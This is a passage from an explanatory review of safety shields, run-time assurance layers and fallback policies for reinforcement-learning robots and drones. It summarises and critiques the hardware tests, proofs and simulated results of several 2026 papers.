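In the first hardware test, a small wheeled robot drove between the corners of a 4-by-3-metre area for three minutes while three people walked through it. Its library had 50 policies, 48 of them for driving in different directions, and PL-CBF simulated each one 3 seconds ahead. The robot steered around the people while heading for its next corner.

In the second, a drone flew among moving spheres, 10 in one flight and 12 in the other. It reached all 11 waypoints in both flights and ended in a stable hover. Its onboard computer took about 32 milliseconds to check 20 policies, which fits within the 50 milliseconds between commands. The simulations included the drone's flight controller and motors, so PL-CBF could account for how quickly the drone would respond.

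The tests show that the method runs fast enough on real machines, but they are weaker evidence that it is safe. Neither test had a baseline, and the spheres existed only in software, so the filter received their positions and speeds directly. Both machines also relied on the laboratory's motion-capture cameras to measure positions. A robot in a hospital would have to detect people and stretchers with its own sensors, and any obstacle it missed would be absent from the simulations.

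Kim and colleagues also say that building libraries during operation that cover a wide range of manoeuvres is an open problem. In their experiments, people designed the types of manoeuvre, even when the program worked out the details for a particular room.

### A backup policy with a learned model

PL-CBF needs a model of the machine before it can simulate anything. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, have the program learn this model while an agent trains. The shield simulates its single backup policy with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict the next state and how uncertain the prediction is.

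Before each step, the program predicts what would happen if the agent took its proposed action and the backup policy then took over for *N* steps. Because the prediction is uncertain, the program represents the path as a series of ellipsoids that should contain the true state with high probability. The agent may take the action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the set where the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The agent improves its own policy by training in the learned models, where unsafe actions do no harm.

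The designer has to supply the backup policy and its safe set in advance. The backup policy is a linear controller, which pushes the system back toward a balance point in proportion to how far it has strayed. The designer also has to know the limits of any disturbances and the level of sensor noise. Training has to start inside the safe set.

The method limits the probability of ever leaving the safe states. If each check allows a risk of 0.01% and a run lasts 1,000 steps, the total risk is at most 10%. The proof assumes that the learned models are well calibrated, meaning that their stated uncertainty covers their actual errors, and that the predicted states are normally distributed.

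The size of the ellipsoids is a weak point in this argument, because Goodall and Belardinelli set it with a rule that is correct only for a single variable. For a risk of 0.01%, the rule gives an ellipsoid that extends 3.72 standard deviations from its centre. With two variables, the true state lies outside such an ellipse about 0.1% of the time, ten times the intended risk, and the gap grows with more variables. A state outside the ellipse may still be safe, so the real risk isn't necessarily ten times as high, but the ellipsoids alone do not justify the stated figure.

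In ten simulated tasks with five runs each, the shielded agents had no violations at the end of training. Two constrained methods without a shield sometimes earned more reward but broke the safety constraint. On one obstacle course, for example, the Lagrangian method earned 34.2 points but was never safe, while the shielded agent earned 22.9 and was always safe. As in *Leave no Trace*, protection was weakest early in training, when the shielded agents had some violations because the models were not yet calibrated.

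The hardest task was Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot never fell and earned exactly 1,000 points, one for each step it stayed healthy, which suggests that it stood still. The shield's backup policy can only hold the robot near one balance point, and hopping takes it too far from that point. The designer would need a backup policy that works over a larger region, and Goodall and Belardinelli call verifying such regions for complex machines an open challenge.

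### A backup policy for one point of balance

*Run-time assurance* is a general name for a layer that monitors a controller and overrides it when necessary. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses it to protect an agent that chooses both an action and how long to hold it. Holding an action for longer saves computation and communication, but the agent cannot correct a mistake until the hold ends.

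The layer predicts one safety-critical quantity, such as the tilt *q* of a pendulum, at the end of the chosen interval τ:

predicted *q* = *q* + τ × (rate of change) + ½τ² × (acceleration)

Suppose the pendulum is tilted by 0.05 radians, falling at 0.2 radians per second and accelerating at 1 radian per second squared. If the agent holds its action for 0.4 seconds, the predicted tilt is 0.21 radians. This exceeds the example's threshold of 0.15 radians, so the layer rejects the action. A linear backup controller then acts for 0.05 seconds, the shortest allowed interval, before the agent can decide again.

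The designer must know the balance point in advance and have a linear model that is accurate around it. The designer applies standard equations to this model to get the backup controller and an energy-like function *V*, which is zero at the balance point and grows with distance from it. Haroon and colleagues prove that *V* does not increase when the backup controller acts, as long as the action is within the motors' limits and the system passes a numerical test.

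This guarantee applies to the linear model, not to the real system. It also doesn't keep every quantity within its threshold, as the paper acknowledges. For example, if *V* is the sum of the squared tilt and the squared speed, *V* falls from 10 to 8 when the tilt rises from 1 to 2 and the speed drops from 3 to 2.

The agents learned to wait longer between decisions than a standard method did, and remained stable. For the pendulum, they waited 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.20 for the standard method. When the researchers replaced the override with an adjustable penalty, the best agents for a simple drone broke the safety rule in up to 35% of their steps. The version with the override never broke it.

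The numerical test failed for the most complex system, a drone with 12 state variables. The linear backup controller was unstable when it held each action for 0.04 seconds, the shortest interval, so a rescue could have made the situation worse. In the linear model, errors in the worst direction grow by 19% per step, or almost sixfold in ten steps.

In the tests, the trained agent never triggered the override, even when the drone's mass differed from the expected value by 30%. Haroon and colleagues note that this is a property of the trained policy under the tested conditions, not a formal guarantee. A record without any overrides also provides no evidence about whether the backup controller would have worked.

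### A fallback policy that guarantees arrival

Malaniya and colleagues' method, the CALF-Wrapper, needs no model of the machine, learned or otherwise. It combines a trained policy with a fallback policy that its designer has already proved will reach a set of goal states, perhaps slowly, and stay there. The proof covers reaching the goal but not avoiding danger, which is why the paper calls this a fallback policy.

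The wrapper uses the trained policy's value function to switch between the trained policy and the fallback policy. It stores a reference value, initially the value of the starting state. If the current state's value exceeds the reference by at least a set amount ν, the trained policy acts and the current value becomes the new reference. Otherwise the fallback policy usually acts, though the trained policy can still act with a probability that shrinks over time. Once the machine is in the goal set, the fallback policy normally has full control.

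The proof works because the trained policy eventually runs out of turns. Suppose the value starts at −300, cannot exceed 0, and must improve by at least 1 each time. The trained policy can then get at most 300 turns through improvement. If the probability of a random turn starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, random turns add about 100 more on average. After the trained policy's last turn, the fallback policy stays in control and takes the machine to the goal. The wrapper is therefore at least as reliable at reaching the goal as the fallback policy alone is proven to be.

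Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, with trained policies of low, medium and high quality. In its most cautious setting, the wrapper reached the goal in all 100 trials for every pairing of task and policy. The fallback policy supplied between 70% and 99.5% of the actions. With a good trained policy, the wrapper could outperform both the trained policy and the fallback policy used alone. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, the trained policy alone succeeded 77% of the time with an average score of −341, and the fallback policy alone always succeeded but scored −373. Together they always succeeded and scored −215.

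A poor trained policy still hurt performance in a test where an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone. With the cautious wrapper, the vehicle reached the opening every time, even when using the worst trained policy, but its average score was −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback policy alone. When the researchers gave the same trained policy more random turns, the vehicle reached the opening within the time limit in as few as 10% of trials.

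Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints. Their theorem also assumes that the fallback policy can reach the goal from every possible state. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the room with the stairwell, because no policy can drive the robot from the foot of the stairs to the door. If the trained policy drives the robot over the edge while it is in control, the fallback policy takes over too late.
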